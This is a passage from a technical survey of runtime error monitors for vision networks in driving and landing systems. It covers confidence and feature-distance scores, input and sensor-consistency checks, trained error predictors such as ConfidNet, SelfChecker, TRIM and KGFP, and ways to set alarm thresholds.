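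The formula assumes that each class's feature vectors form a bell-shaped cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that this is badly wrong for some networks, whose feature vectors vary in length far more than the assumption allows. Scores then rise with vector length, whether or not the image is familiar. A completely black image often produces a short vector and passes as familiar. A threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images let through 58.2% of unfamiliar ones with one network, and 31.3% with another that was slightly less accurate at classification.

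Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the distance. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks, and the best result missed 18.4% of the same set of unfamiliar images. The change adds almost no computation, so it is worth trying before using the original version on a large network.

**The k-nearest-neighbour score** is the distance from h to the k-th closest training vector. With k = 1, A scores 1.41 and B scores 0.71, the same ranking as the Mahalanobis distance gives. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but the monitor must store and search the training vectors. A million images with 1,024 features each require about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis distance needs only about two million numbers for a thousand classes. A familiar object that is rare in the training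 data can also have distant neighbours and cause a false alarm.

A monitor based on **neuron activation patterns** records each neuron as on or off and raises an alarm when the combination never occurred in training. If a neuron counts as on above 2.5, the four training images produce off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on, which are all the possible patterns, so this monitor would never raise an alarm. With fifty neurons, there are about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, and many ordinary images will produce a new one and cause a false alarm. To reduce false alarms, the developer can monitor fewer neurons or accept patterns that differ from a known one in only a few places. Cheng and colleagues describe a compact way to store the patterns so that the time for a check grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

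All of these methods are also affected by features that have nothing to do with novelty. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the combinations of features that best revealed a given set of unfamiliar images, which improved its ranking by more than ten percentage points on average. But a selection that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what novelties to expect cannot make the selection.

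### Checking for the features a landing network needs

These methods raise an alarm when something unusual appears in the features. For their runway network, Valentin and colleagues instead propose rejecting an image unless the features needed for the task are present.

The network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so Valentin and colleagues searched for 512 directions in this space, chosen so that adding up at most eight of them approximates any patch. They then compared how often each direction was active in runway images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite imagery. They classed directions that appeared at similar rates in all four as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and directions concentrated in one or two as style, such as a colour palette or a rendering artefact.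 The part of the network that locates the runway corners placed about 82% of its weight on content.

The monitor sets a_j to 1 if direction j is active in a summary of the image and to 0 otherwise. It then estimates the probability that the network has what it needs:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = b + Σ β_j a_j

Valentin and colleagues required b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. An image with no relevant features therefore gets a probability of at most one half, and each relevant feature can only raise it. The fitted monitor used 34 of the 512 directions, and 78% of those were content directions. Given one image with the runway and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the runway image 96% of the time. The monitor adds little computation and, unlike a distance score, lets an engineer see which expected features were missing.

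However, the 96% comes from an easy test. The images without a runway were crops from the same pictures, cut so that all four corners lay outside the frame. Fitting the monitor also required such crops, so it used examples of impossible inputs, though not recorded errors. The experiment did not test whether the monitor can detect that the network has misplaced the corners of a visible runway, which is a different problem from detecting that the runway is absent.

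Relying on content doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, placed 80% of its weight on content, but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. The sorting can also misclassify features, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. If all four sources show only clear skies, it will count a feature that depends on a clear sky as content.

### Scores from the input

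A monitor can also check the image before the network processes it. For example, the developer can compute the average brightness of each training image and find the values that cut off the darkest 0.5% and the brightest 0.5%. The monitor then raises an alarm for any image outside this range. The check takes one pass over the pixels, and the developer can treat contrast or sharpness in the same way. But false alarms accumulate as checks are added, so ten independent checks that each reject 1% of normal images together reject almost 10%.

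Such a check detects a covered lens or a camera pointed at the sun. It misses small problems, such as a smear in front of one pedestrian, because they barely change the image's average. It also rejects dark images that the network would have handled correctly.

Reconstruction error is more ambitious. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it. The score is the squared difference between the image x and the rebuilt version g(x):

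‖x − g(x)‖²

The autoencoder learns only from normal images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Schotschneider and colleagues cite a version that detected unfamiliar images in collections of digits, clothing and household objects. Road scenes are harder. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills 0.05% of a full-HD image, so even a complete failure to rebuild that person hardly affects the total reconstruction error. A powerful model may also rebuild unfamiliar things well. Li and colleagues found that an image generator trained on ImageNet often accurately restored noisy pictures of textures absent from its training data. The method also requires running a second network on every image.

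A developer who knows which camera faults to expect can create artificial examples of them. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a monitor on driving images with twelve simulated faults, including fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. It estimates the severity s_i of each fault between 0 and 1, and combines the estimates into a health index:

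H = Π (1 − s_i)^(w_i)

The weight w_i is 1.84 for a blocked lens and 0.76 for image compression. At a severity of 0.4, a blocked lens therefore lowers the index to 0.39, while compression lowers it only to 0.68. Because the factors multiply, one serious fault is enough to bring the index close to zero.

Aher made each fault gradually worse until an object detector lost a fifth of its accuracy, and recorded which signals gave a warning before that point. The health index gave a warning 0.47 units before it on the severity scale, and the distance from the features of clean images 0.19 units before it. Three standard measures of image quality and the detector's own confidence gave no early warning, although the confidence followed the loss of accuracy closely.

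This comparison favours the health index, because its training included the same simulated faults. The index gave a warning for all twelve faults, although five of them never reduced the detector's accuracy by as much as a fifth. Many of these warnings would count as false alarms if the goal were to detect errors. Without further training, the monitor recognised real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84%, so some of what it learned carries over to real weather.

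### Consistency over time and between sensors

A consistency check tests whether the network's outputs may have violated known facts about the world. The flickering label in the Tempe crash, for example, violated the fact that an object keeps its class. A monitor can count how often a tracked object's label changes and raise an alarm after, say, three changes in ten images. This takes little computation, but at ten images a second the evidence can take up to a second to arrive. The labels of distant objects also flicker harmlessly, which can cause false alarms, and the check misses an object that gets the same wrong label in every image.

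Simple geometry provides a check on box sizes. In an ordinary camera, an object's height in pixels is the focal length times its real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall should appear 85 pixels high at 20 metres. A pedestrian box 250 pixels high at that distance would imply someone five metres tall. The check can expose a false box or one of the wrong size, but only if the distance is right. If the distance comes from the same camera network, one mistake can make the box height and the distance wrong in ways that still agree with each other.

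Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that learns such rules from the training labels. It divides the image into regions and records the locations and sizes of the objects in each, then raises an alarm when a detection matches none of the records. They also describe PerceMon, which lets engineers write rules about how objects may move and change over time. PerceMon slows sharply as the number of objects in an image grows, which is a drawback on a crowded street.

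A second sensor provides a separate check on the camera network. Suppose the camera network places a cyclist 12 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, while lidar measures 14 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the difference should have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.1²), or 0.51 metres. The actual difference of 2 metres is 3.9 times as large, so at least one sensor is probably wrong, though the comparison does not show which. If lidar returns points where the camera network reports an empty road, the network may have missed an object.

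Comparing two sensors requires additional hardware and careful alignment. If the sensors are moving at 20 metres a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds between their measurements can make their distances to a stationary object differ by one metre. Errors with a shared cause are harder to deal with. Heavy fog, for example, can degrade both sensors at once and leave them in agreement.

Similar comparisons are possible with a single camera. Schotschneider and colleagues cite work by Klingner and colleagues that compares the edges in an image with those in the network's depth map and in its division of the scene into objects. An attack that disturbs one of these outputs may misalign the edges.

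### The objection to classifier scores

Li and colleagues consider most classifier-based scores fundamentally unsuited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Output scores measure how undecided the network is between its known labels, and feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those seen in training. Neither measures the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. If training did not require the network to learn what sets a new class apart, a better scoring formula cannot recover that information from the network's features.

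To measure how much information is missing, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. On a difficult set of unfamiliar classes, the classifier's ranking still fell more than five percentage points short of perfect, even with the largest network they tested.

The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Adding the MSP and Mahalanobis scores helped with textures, but gave no clear advantage on two other sets. Li and colleagues also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines.

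Modelling the training data directly has the same difficulty. Such a model estimates p(x), the probability of an image under the training distribution. Deciding whether the image is unfamiliar means comparing p(x) with the image's probability under the distribution of unfamiliar images, and nobody knows that distribution.

A network's uncertainty between known labels still helps to catch errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 scores on 56 networks that had the same design and training images but were trained in different ways. The table gives its results for three of those scores. The third, Gram, uses statistical relationships between features throughout the network. Each percentage is the chance that the score ranks the first kind of image as more suspect than the second, so 50% is no better than guessing.

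| Score | Familiar but misclassified vs familiar and correct | Unfamiliar vs familiar and correct | Unfamiliar vs familiar but misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| k-nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Gram | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

MSP is the best of the three in the two columns that matter for an error monitor. It ranks behind the other two on novelty detection overall, but its only weak result is in the last column, where it fails to separate unfamiliar images from familiar images that the network gets wrong. An error monitor should reject both, so it doesn't need to separate them. Gram appears excellent at novelty detection but gives no information about errors on familiar images.

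Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as MSP remain competitive on standard tests, and that training on more varied data usually helps. Their argument also has little bearing on lidar comparisons or rules about object size, because these use information from outside the classifier. The argument remains convincing when a new object's features coincide with those of a known class, because the network will then be wrong with high confidence while its outputs and features both look normal.

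### How the scores rank now

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two kinds of network. Scores based on softmax probabilities, including MSP and generalised entropy, were best at detecting errors on familiar images on both kinds of network. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting failures.

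The ranking for unfamiliar images is less stable. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest raw score did best when the unfamiliar images were close to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar to that data. On vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the leading scores mostly measured how well a few main directions reconstruct the features. Dividing each feature vector by its length improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the comparisons on convolutional networks and 61% of those on transformers, but the improved distance still rarely ranked among the best scores on these small images. In an additional test on ImageNet, this normalised version ranked first more often than any other score.

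The network's training method also affects how well a score works. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the particular combination of score and training method explained 21% of the variation in results, far more than either did alone. Several leading scores, including ReAct, did best on networks trained in the standard way and did worse with newer methods that made the classifier more accurate. Retraining the network to improve its accuracy could therefore make an unchanged monitor less effective, so the developer has to test the two together again.

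Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well from the geometry of a network's features alone, without any unfamiliar images. When they moved from one convolutional design to another, the best score on their predicted shortlist came 55 to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score. On transformers, a random shortlist of the same length worked about as well, so the method cannot yet replace testing.

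For a classifier, MSP or entropy is the sensible starting point, since both need almost no extra computation and do well on familiar errors. A feature score is worth adding if it catches further errors on the developer's own network. But both of these large comparisons cover only image classification, so they don't show which signals best detect missed pedestrians or misplaced runway corners.

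## Training a second model to predict errors

Confidence and feature scores work only when errors coincide with low confidence or unusual features. A developer with labelled data can instead find the network's actual errors and train a second model, an error predictor, to recognise the circumstances in which they occur. This targets correctness directly, but the predictor can learn only from errors that somebody has already collected.

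### The procedure

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) apply the method to detectors that find vehicles and people in road images. They split the 7,481 labelled images of KITTI, a driving dataset, into 60% for training the detector, 20% for training the error predictor and 20% for testing it. After training the detector, they froze it so that its errors would stay the same, then ran it on the predictor's training images. They labelled each image 1 if the detector missed at least one object in it, and 0 otherwise. They then trained the predictor to output this label from the detector's internal features.

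Errors are usually the rarer class, so a predictor can look accurate by declaring nearly everything correct. Keser and Knoll counter this by giving each error more weight in training. If y is the label and q the predicted probability of an error, the predictor minimises

−[w y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

where w is the number of correct images divided by the number of images with errors. If one image in ten contains an error, w is 9. The weight also distorts q. An image with a true 10% chance of error now gets a q of 0.5, so the output is only a ranking until someone calibrates it.

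The labels also contain errors. If the annotators and the detector both miss a distant pedestrian, the image counts as correct and the predictor learns to accept it. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms on images with unlabelled objects, and suggest that their predictor had detected gaps in the annotation. But the detector had found those objects, so there was no missed object to flag.

### Why the network's own training data won't do

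Errors would be easier to collect from the images that the network was trained on, but a good network makes very few errors on them. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Guérin and colleagues used, for example, misclassified about 0.3% of its training images and 6.3% of its test images. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) warns that error predictors may fail because few or no misclassified training examples are left to learn from.

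The network makes few errors on its training images, and those few are a biased sample. Many will be on mislabelled or very hard images that the network could not fit even after seeing them repeatedly. The errors that matter on the road mostly come from poor generalisation to new images, and training images cannot provide examples of these.

Held-out data solves the shortage of errors in the training data only if there is enough of it. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained one version of their predictor, ConfidNet, on the classifier's training images and another on a held-out tenth of the data. The held-out version was worse in five of six tests. On one set of handwritten digits, a measure of how well it picked out errors fell from 57.3% to 33.4%. The classifier was more than 97% accurate on these digits, so the small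 held-out set also contained few errors. The held-out version was better only on CIFAR-100, by 0.2 points, where the classifier was 96% accurate on training images and 66% accurate on held-out ones.

The developer needs many held-out errors to train the second model, and collecting them takes more labelled images as the network improves. A network that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 500 errors on 50,000 labelled images, none of which can be used to train the network itself.

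### Error predictors for classifiers

ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class, rather than a binary label of right or wrong. For example, a classifier might assign an image of a bicycle probabilities of 0.54 for pedestrian, 0.45 for bicycle and 0.01 for vehicle. Its top confidence is 0.54, but ConfidNet's target is 0.45. A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the classifier's answer is correct, and one below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees that it is wrong. Between these values, the answer may be right or wrong.

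The true class is unknown on the road, so ConfidNet uses the classifier's late features to estimate the probability the classifier assigned to that class. Even correctly classified images are useful in training, because a target of 0.6 marks a closer call than a target of 0.99. The improvement over softmax was small. On CamVid, a dataset of road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel, AUROC rose from 84.4% to 85.0%. AUROC, a common measure, is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, so guessing yields 50%.

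Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, keep the softmax confidence and learn a correction to it. Their system, RED, computes a residual for each labelled example:

r = c − p

The residual is c − p, where p is the classifier's top softmax value and c is 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer has a residual of −0.9 and a right one has a residual of 0.1. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value from the values at similar points, then predicts the residual for a new input. If it predicts −0.3 for an input classified with 0.9 confidence, adding the two gives a score of 0.6.

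The Gaussian process also gives the uncertainty of its estimate. Far from all known examples, the predicted residual shrinks towards zero and the uncertainty grows, so RED falls back on the original softmax value, which makes it safe to add. In a large benchmark, RED detected errors significantly better than softmax confidence on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. But softmax is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor built on RED should also use the Gaussian process's uncertainty. RED cannot be trained if the classifier has made no errors.

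In the same study, ConfidNet did slightly worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, which contradicts the result of Corbière and colleagues. Qiu and Miikkulainen gave every method only the classifier's raw scores as input, so ConfidNet lacked the richer features it was designed to use.

SelfChecker, described in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021), makes more limited use of held-out errors. It records how each layer's features are distributed for each class in the training data. For a new image, it finds the class whose distribution best fits the features at each layer. In one example, a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the best-fitting classes at its three layers were 1, 6 and 6. SelfChecker raises an alarm when the best-fitting class differs from the network's answer at most of a chosen set of layers, after a further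 check meant to reduce false alarms. It uses the held-out data to choose these layers separately for each class the network can predict.

Xiao and colleagues compared four monitors on ten combinations of network and dataset. The table gives the averages. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
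| SelfChecker | 60.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |
| ConfidNet | 54.3% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| Dissector | 60.1% | 7.7% | 57.8% |
| SelfOracle | 10.7% | 5.3% | 10.3% |

SelfChecker outperforms Dissector, which trains extra classifiers on the internal layers, almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. SelfOracle is a weak baseline here because it was designed for video, not single photographs. ConfidNet was trained on the same images as the classifiers, and Xiao and colleagues attribute its poor result to overfitting to the few errors the classifiers made on those images. The comparison therefore does not show how well ConfidNet would perform if it were trained on many errors from held-out images.

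Even the best monitor in the table misses about 39% of errors. In a test on a network that steers a car, SelfChecker caught 201 of 203 errors, but its F1 of 49.9% implies about 400 false alarms, or two for each correct one. SelfChecker also assumes that the images in use resemble the training and held-out data.

### Error predictors for object detectors

A missed object leaves no box to score, so researchers train error predictors for detectors on the features of the whole scene. Rahman (2021), in *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection*, predicted when a detector's average precision on an image would fall below a critical threshold. Keser and Knoll note that this measure averages over classes and can hide a single missed object, so they label the misses directly.

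Later researchers looked for the best features to use. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz et al., 2023) found that raw features can mislead the predictor, and that processing them first reduced the ratio of missed errors by 14% on a large set of American road images. Keser and Knoll combined features from four stages of the detector and let the predictor learn how much weight to give each. They compared this predictor with one that used only the detector's confidence scores. The table gives AUROC for two detectors on KITTI and on BDD100K, whose images vary more in weather and lighting.

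| Detector and data | Confidence scores only | Features from four stages |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 70.1% | 71.6% |

Internal features helped a lot on KITTI but hardly at all on the more varied images, which are closer to what a deployed car would encounter.

Lidar detectors are harder to monitor. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz et al., 2024) reports that features from earlier layers reveal errors better but require more computation. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reduces that computation by keeping only five statistics per feature channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and passing the last four scans to a small network. The training label is 1 if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50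 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side.

TRIM's best version reached an AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 68.6% for the same predictor with a single scan. The detector's own confidence scored 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because scans with errors tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top confidence. When TRIM is set to catch 95% of the scans with errors, it also flags 75.9% of the scans without errors. On the test set, where 918 of the 6,019 scans had errors, that would mean about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. About 18% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if scans were picked at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using TRIM as one signal among several.

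### Comparing the detector with a foundation model

All of these predictors rely on what the monitored network has extracted from the scene. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes KGFP, a monitor that also uses a second model. It compares the features of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with those of DINO, a large vision model that learned from images without labels. DINO is a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model trained on broad data for many possible uses.

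The label is 1 if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in the image and 0 if it found everyone. All other objects are ignored. KGFP computes its score in four steps:

1. It takes YOLOv8's features at three resolutions, suited to small, medium and large objects, and merges them.
2. It runs DINO on the same image, which yields 768 numbers describing the whole scene.
3. It refines the merged detector features with attention, an operation that lets parts of the image exchange information and also draw on DINO's description.
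4. It condenses each side into 64 numbers, giving a detector vector a and a DINO vector b, and computes their cosine similarity:

s = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity s is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. KGFP treats (1 − s)/2 as the probability that the detector missed a person. YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen. Training adjusts only the parts between them, so that the vectors align on images where the detector found everyone and diverge on images where it missed someone.

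Zimmermann and colleagues chose this design so that the monitor would raise an alarm by default. Two random vectors with 64 entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, and KGFP accepts an image only if s is above 0.843. If an unfamiliar scene made either vector effectively random, the monitor would reject the image. But the training does not ensure that unfamiliar scenes do this. The detector vector also already contains information from DINO, so the two vectors are not independent.

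Zimmermann and colleagues derived both the error labels and the threshold from the images on which YOLOv8 had been trained, which are part of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. This departs from the procedure of using held-out data, but YOLOv8 evidently made enough errors on its training images for the monitor to learn from. They set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate and measured person recall, the share of people that YOLOv8 found, in the images the monitor accepted. They kept the same threshold for six shifted domains, which include bad weather, drawings and tattoos. The table also shows k-nearest neighbour, the distance score that needs no examples of errors.

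| Images | No monitor | KGFP | k-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% |
| Weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Average of the six shifted domains | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

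KGFP cuts the share of people missed in ordinary photographs from 35.7% to 15.5%. It raises recall only by rejecting images, not by finding more people, and the recall figure alone doesn't show how many images it rejects. Crowded scenes probably make up many of the rejections, because COCO's test images contain four people on average and a single miss makes an image count as unsafe.

Most of the benefit disappears on the shifted domains, where recall rises by about five points and the network still misses two-thirds of the people in accepted images. The paper's conclusion puts person recall at 85% "on both ID [in-distribution] data and novel visual domains", but its table shows an average of 34.2% across the shifted domains, with none above 71.4%.

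KGFP's AUROC falls less sharply, from 92.9% on COCO to an average of 80.3% on the shifted domains. The score still ranks most unsafe images above most safe ones, so part of the loss probably comes from a threshold that no longer suits the images. A developer could choose a new threshold using labelled examples from the new domain, but won't have such examples for unforeseen conditions.

### How much the error labels contribute

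On COCO, KGFP reaches an AUROC of 92.9%, against 54.3% for the best of three unsupervised scores, but Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven. The unsupervised scores were built using only images in which YOLOv8 had detected every person, without any error labels. They also measure how unusual an image is, while most misses on COCO occur in ordinary images.

A fairer comparison for KGFP is a predictor trained on the same error labels. One that used only DINO's features reached a person recall of 69.1%. Another used the same two sources of features as KGFP but replaced the cosine comparison with an ordinary small network. It reached 83.7% on COCO and matched KGFP's 34.2% on the shifted domains. The cosine score therefore contributes less than one point, and most of the gain comes from combining error labels with the detector's features. The paper's ablations, which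 remove or replace one part at a time, do not include a predictor trained only on YOLOv8's features, so it is unclear how much DINO adds.

A foundation model can also monitor a network without error labels. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) does this for networks that outline structures in medical images, by measuring the Mahalanobis distance between DINO-type features of a new case and those of reference cases on which the network works well. In the tests on COCO, a comparable score based on DINO features reached a recall of 65.2%, barely above the 64.3% without a monitor.

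For classifiers, the labels seem to matter less. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) combines softmax confidence with a distance score. To compute the distance, the method removes the main directions of variation from the features, because softmax already reflects most of what those contain, and measures how far the remainder lies from training images of the predicted class. It uses held-out labels to put the two signals on a common scale and weight them, but it trains no second network. The combination matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 test conditions across five networks, though the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 83.2% to 84.1% on the network where softmax was weakest, and by less than 0.1 points on the one where it was strongest.

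A trained predictor for a classifier should have to beat this combination before a developer takes on the extra work of collecting errors. A predictor that beats softmax confidence may still raise many false alarms. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) reports that 62%, 66% and 49% of its error detector's alarms were correct in three tests, all higher than for softmax confidence. The case for error labels is much stronger for missed objects, as long as conditions resemble those in which the developer collected the errors. When conditions shifted in the KGFP tests, the predictor trained on error labels led k-nearest neighbour by only 1.4 points.

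### Errors that both models share

A predictor that takes the network's features as input misses errors caused by information those features lack. If a pedestrian in dark clothing barely changes the features, the predictor receives nearly the same input as it would for an empty road. Held-out data from the same source as the network's training data also has the same gaps, so if the training data contained no dogs, the predictor will probably have no examples of how the network responds to them.

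A predictor's test results can be misleading if it fails in the same conditions as the network. Suppose a network misses 100 pedestrians, half of them in fog, and the predictor caught 80% of misses when tested in clear weather. If it also catches 80% in fog, 20 misses go undetected. If fog hides the pedestrians from the predictor too, and it catches none of those 50 misses, the total rises to 60.

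Shin and Kim acknowledge a related limit of their combination, which cannot detect a confident error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. The main argument for using DINO is that a second model with different training should share fewer errors with the network. Zimmermann and colleagues also claim that the two vectors will diverge when the input is new to DINO too. The cartoons are evidence against this, because YOLOv8 missed about 81% of the people in the cartoons that KGFP accepted. If the vectors reliably diverged on cartoons, KGFP would have rejected nearly every cartoon with a missed person. An attacker might also find a change to the image that fools both models at once.

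### The cost of a second model

Predictors that reuse the network's features need little computing time. TRIM's final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarise the features. The combination by Shin and Kim adds about 0.05 milliseconds per image on a graphics card. SelfChecker adds 35 milliseconds, about a third of the 100 milliseconds available per image when a camera network processes ten images a second.

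KGFP has only 2.6 million parameters of its own, but it also has to run DINO, which has 86 million, on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues expect a significant overhead but give no timings. They suggest checking only some video frames. If a car at 45 mph checked every fifth frame from a camera that records ten a second, it could travel ten metres between checks.

An error predictor learns the mistakes of one particular network, and retraining that network fixes some of them and introduces others. After each retraining, the developer has to run the new version on held-out data, mark its errors and train the predictor again. The labelled images can be reused as long as nobody has added them to the network's training data.

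## Setting the threshold of a binary alarm

To turn an error score into an alarm, the developer must choose a threshold, whether the score comes from softmax values, a distance in feature space or a trained predictor. Dang, Delmas and colleagues note in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that researchers have given this step little attention, although a good monitor with a poor threshold can leave a system unsafe. The developer can choose the threshold in four ways.

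| Rule | What the developer needs | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the false alarm rate | scores of correct outputs | the miss rate |
| Minimise the expected cost | a calibrated error probability and the cost of each mistake | both rates, which follow from the costs |
| Tune on known or simulated errors | labelled errors of the kinds expected in use | performance on other kinds of error |
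| Bound the miss rate | a few dozen separate past errors | the false alarm rate |

### Fixing the false alarm rate

The developer collects the scores of outputs known to be correct and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them lies above it. With 1,000 correct outputs and a target of 5%, the threshold goes between the 950th and 951st lowest scores. Dario and colleagues used a similar rule to check runway images, rejecting those with the most extreme values of brightness, saturation and two other properties.

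This rule is popular because it requires no examples of errors. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) likewise argues that familiar data are enough to set a novelty detector's false alarm rate, but not to balance false alarms against misses. The rule doesn't control the miss rate, which is the share of errors that score below the threshold.

The correct outputs used to set the threshold should come from data the network has not trained on. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data to flag 10% of familiar inputs. On new familiar inputs, the detectors flagged an average of 19.4% across 96 combinations of data and network. Thresholds set on held-out data gave 10.0%. A developer who reuses the training images may therefore get nearly twice as many false alarms as intended, even if all the inputs are familiar.

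### Minimising the expected cost

Let q be the probability that the current output is wrong, C_miss the cost of accepting a wrong output, and C_false the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting the output costs q × C_miss on average, while an alarm costs (1 − q) × C_false. The alarm is cheaper when

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold for the probability of error is 1%, and if it is only as bad as nine, the threshold is 10%. The harm from a miss or a false alarm can also vary with the situation. Braking unnecessarily is worse on a motorway with a lorry close behind than in an empty car park, so the threshold should be higher on the motorway.

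The rule works only if q is a true probability. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the monitor assigns q = 0.5% to outputs that are actually wrong 5% of the time. The system accepts them, and the average harm per output equals that of 4.95 false alarms, compared with 0.95 if it had rejected them.

A developer who minimises the number of mistakes treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, which puts the threshold at a 50% chance of failure. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with a small example. A robot takes a measurement that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. It fails if the measurement plus some unknown noise, spread evenly over the same range, reaches 1, which happens in 12.5% of runs. Yet even at the highest possible measurement, the chance of failure is only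 50%, so the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes never raises an alarm, and more data would not change that.

If a miss instead counts as much as nine false alarms, the threshold drops to 10%, which corresponds to a measurement of 0.2. The alarm then catches 96% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 32%.

### Tuning on known errors

With enough labelled errors, the developer can try every threshold on a tuning set and keep the one that performs best. The result depends on which errors the set contains. Dang and colleagues measured this with 24 monitors for image classifiers. They applied four scores (MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) to six networks. As in the tests by Guérin and colleagues, each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time, made up of new classes, altered images and attacks. The tuning set took one of four forms:

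- familiar images only, including those the network misclassified
- familiar images and examples of the threat the monitor would face
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The final test always used new familiar images and new examples of the one threat.

The measure of performance caused trouble first. When Dang and colleagues chose thresholds by F1, the monitor ended up rejecting every test image in 116 of 864 runs. F1 gives no credit for accepting correct outputs, so if 90% of a tuning set consists of errors, rejecting everything earns an F1 of 95%. They tried two remedies. One was to balance the tuning set by repeating examples of the rarer kind. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean:

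g = √(share of errors caught × share of correct outputs accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero.

Thresholds tuned on the real threat performed best. Adding the eight other threats to familiar images helped when tuning used balanced F1 but hurt when it used the g-mean. Without knowledge of the threat, the best choice was to tune on familiar images alone with the g-mean. Even adding the real threat to the other eight made no significant difference, because its examples were diluted among the rest.

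Dang and colleagues report rankings and significance tests, not an average loss, but they give figures for one case, a Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 network tested on adversarial images.

| Tuning data | Errors caught (g-mean) | False alarm rate (g-mean) | Errors caught (balanced F1) | False alarm rate (balanced F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images and the real threat | 87.9% | 28.7% | 90.9% | 31.9% |
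| Familiar images only | 90.9% | 31.9% | 97.1% | 45.1% |
| Familiar images and other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% | 93.7% | 35.1% |

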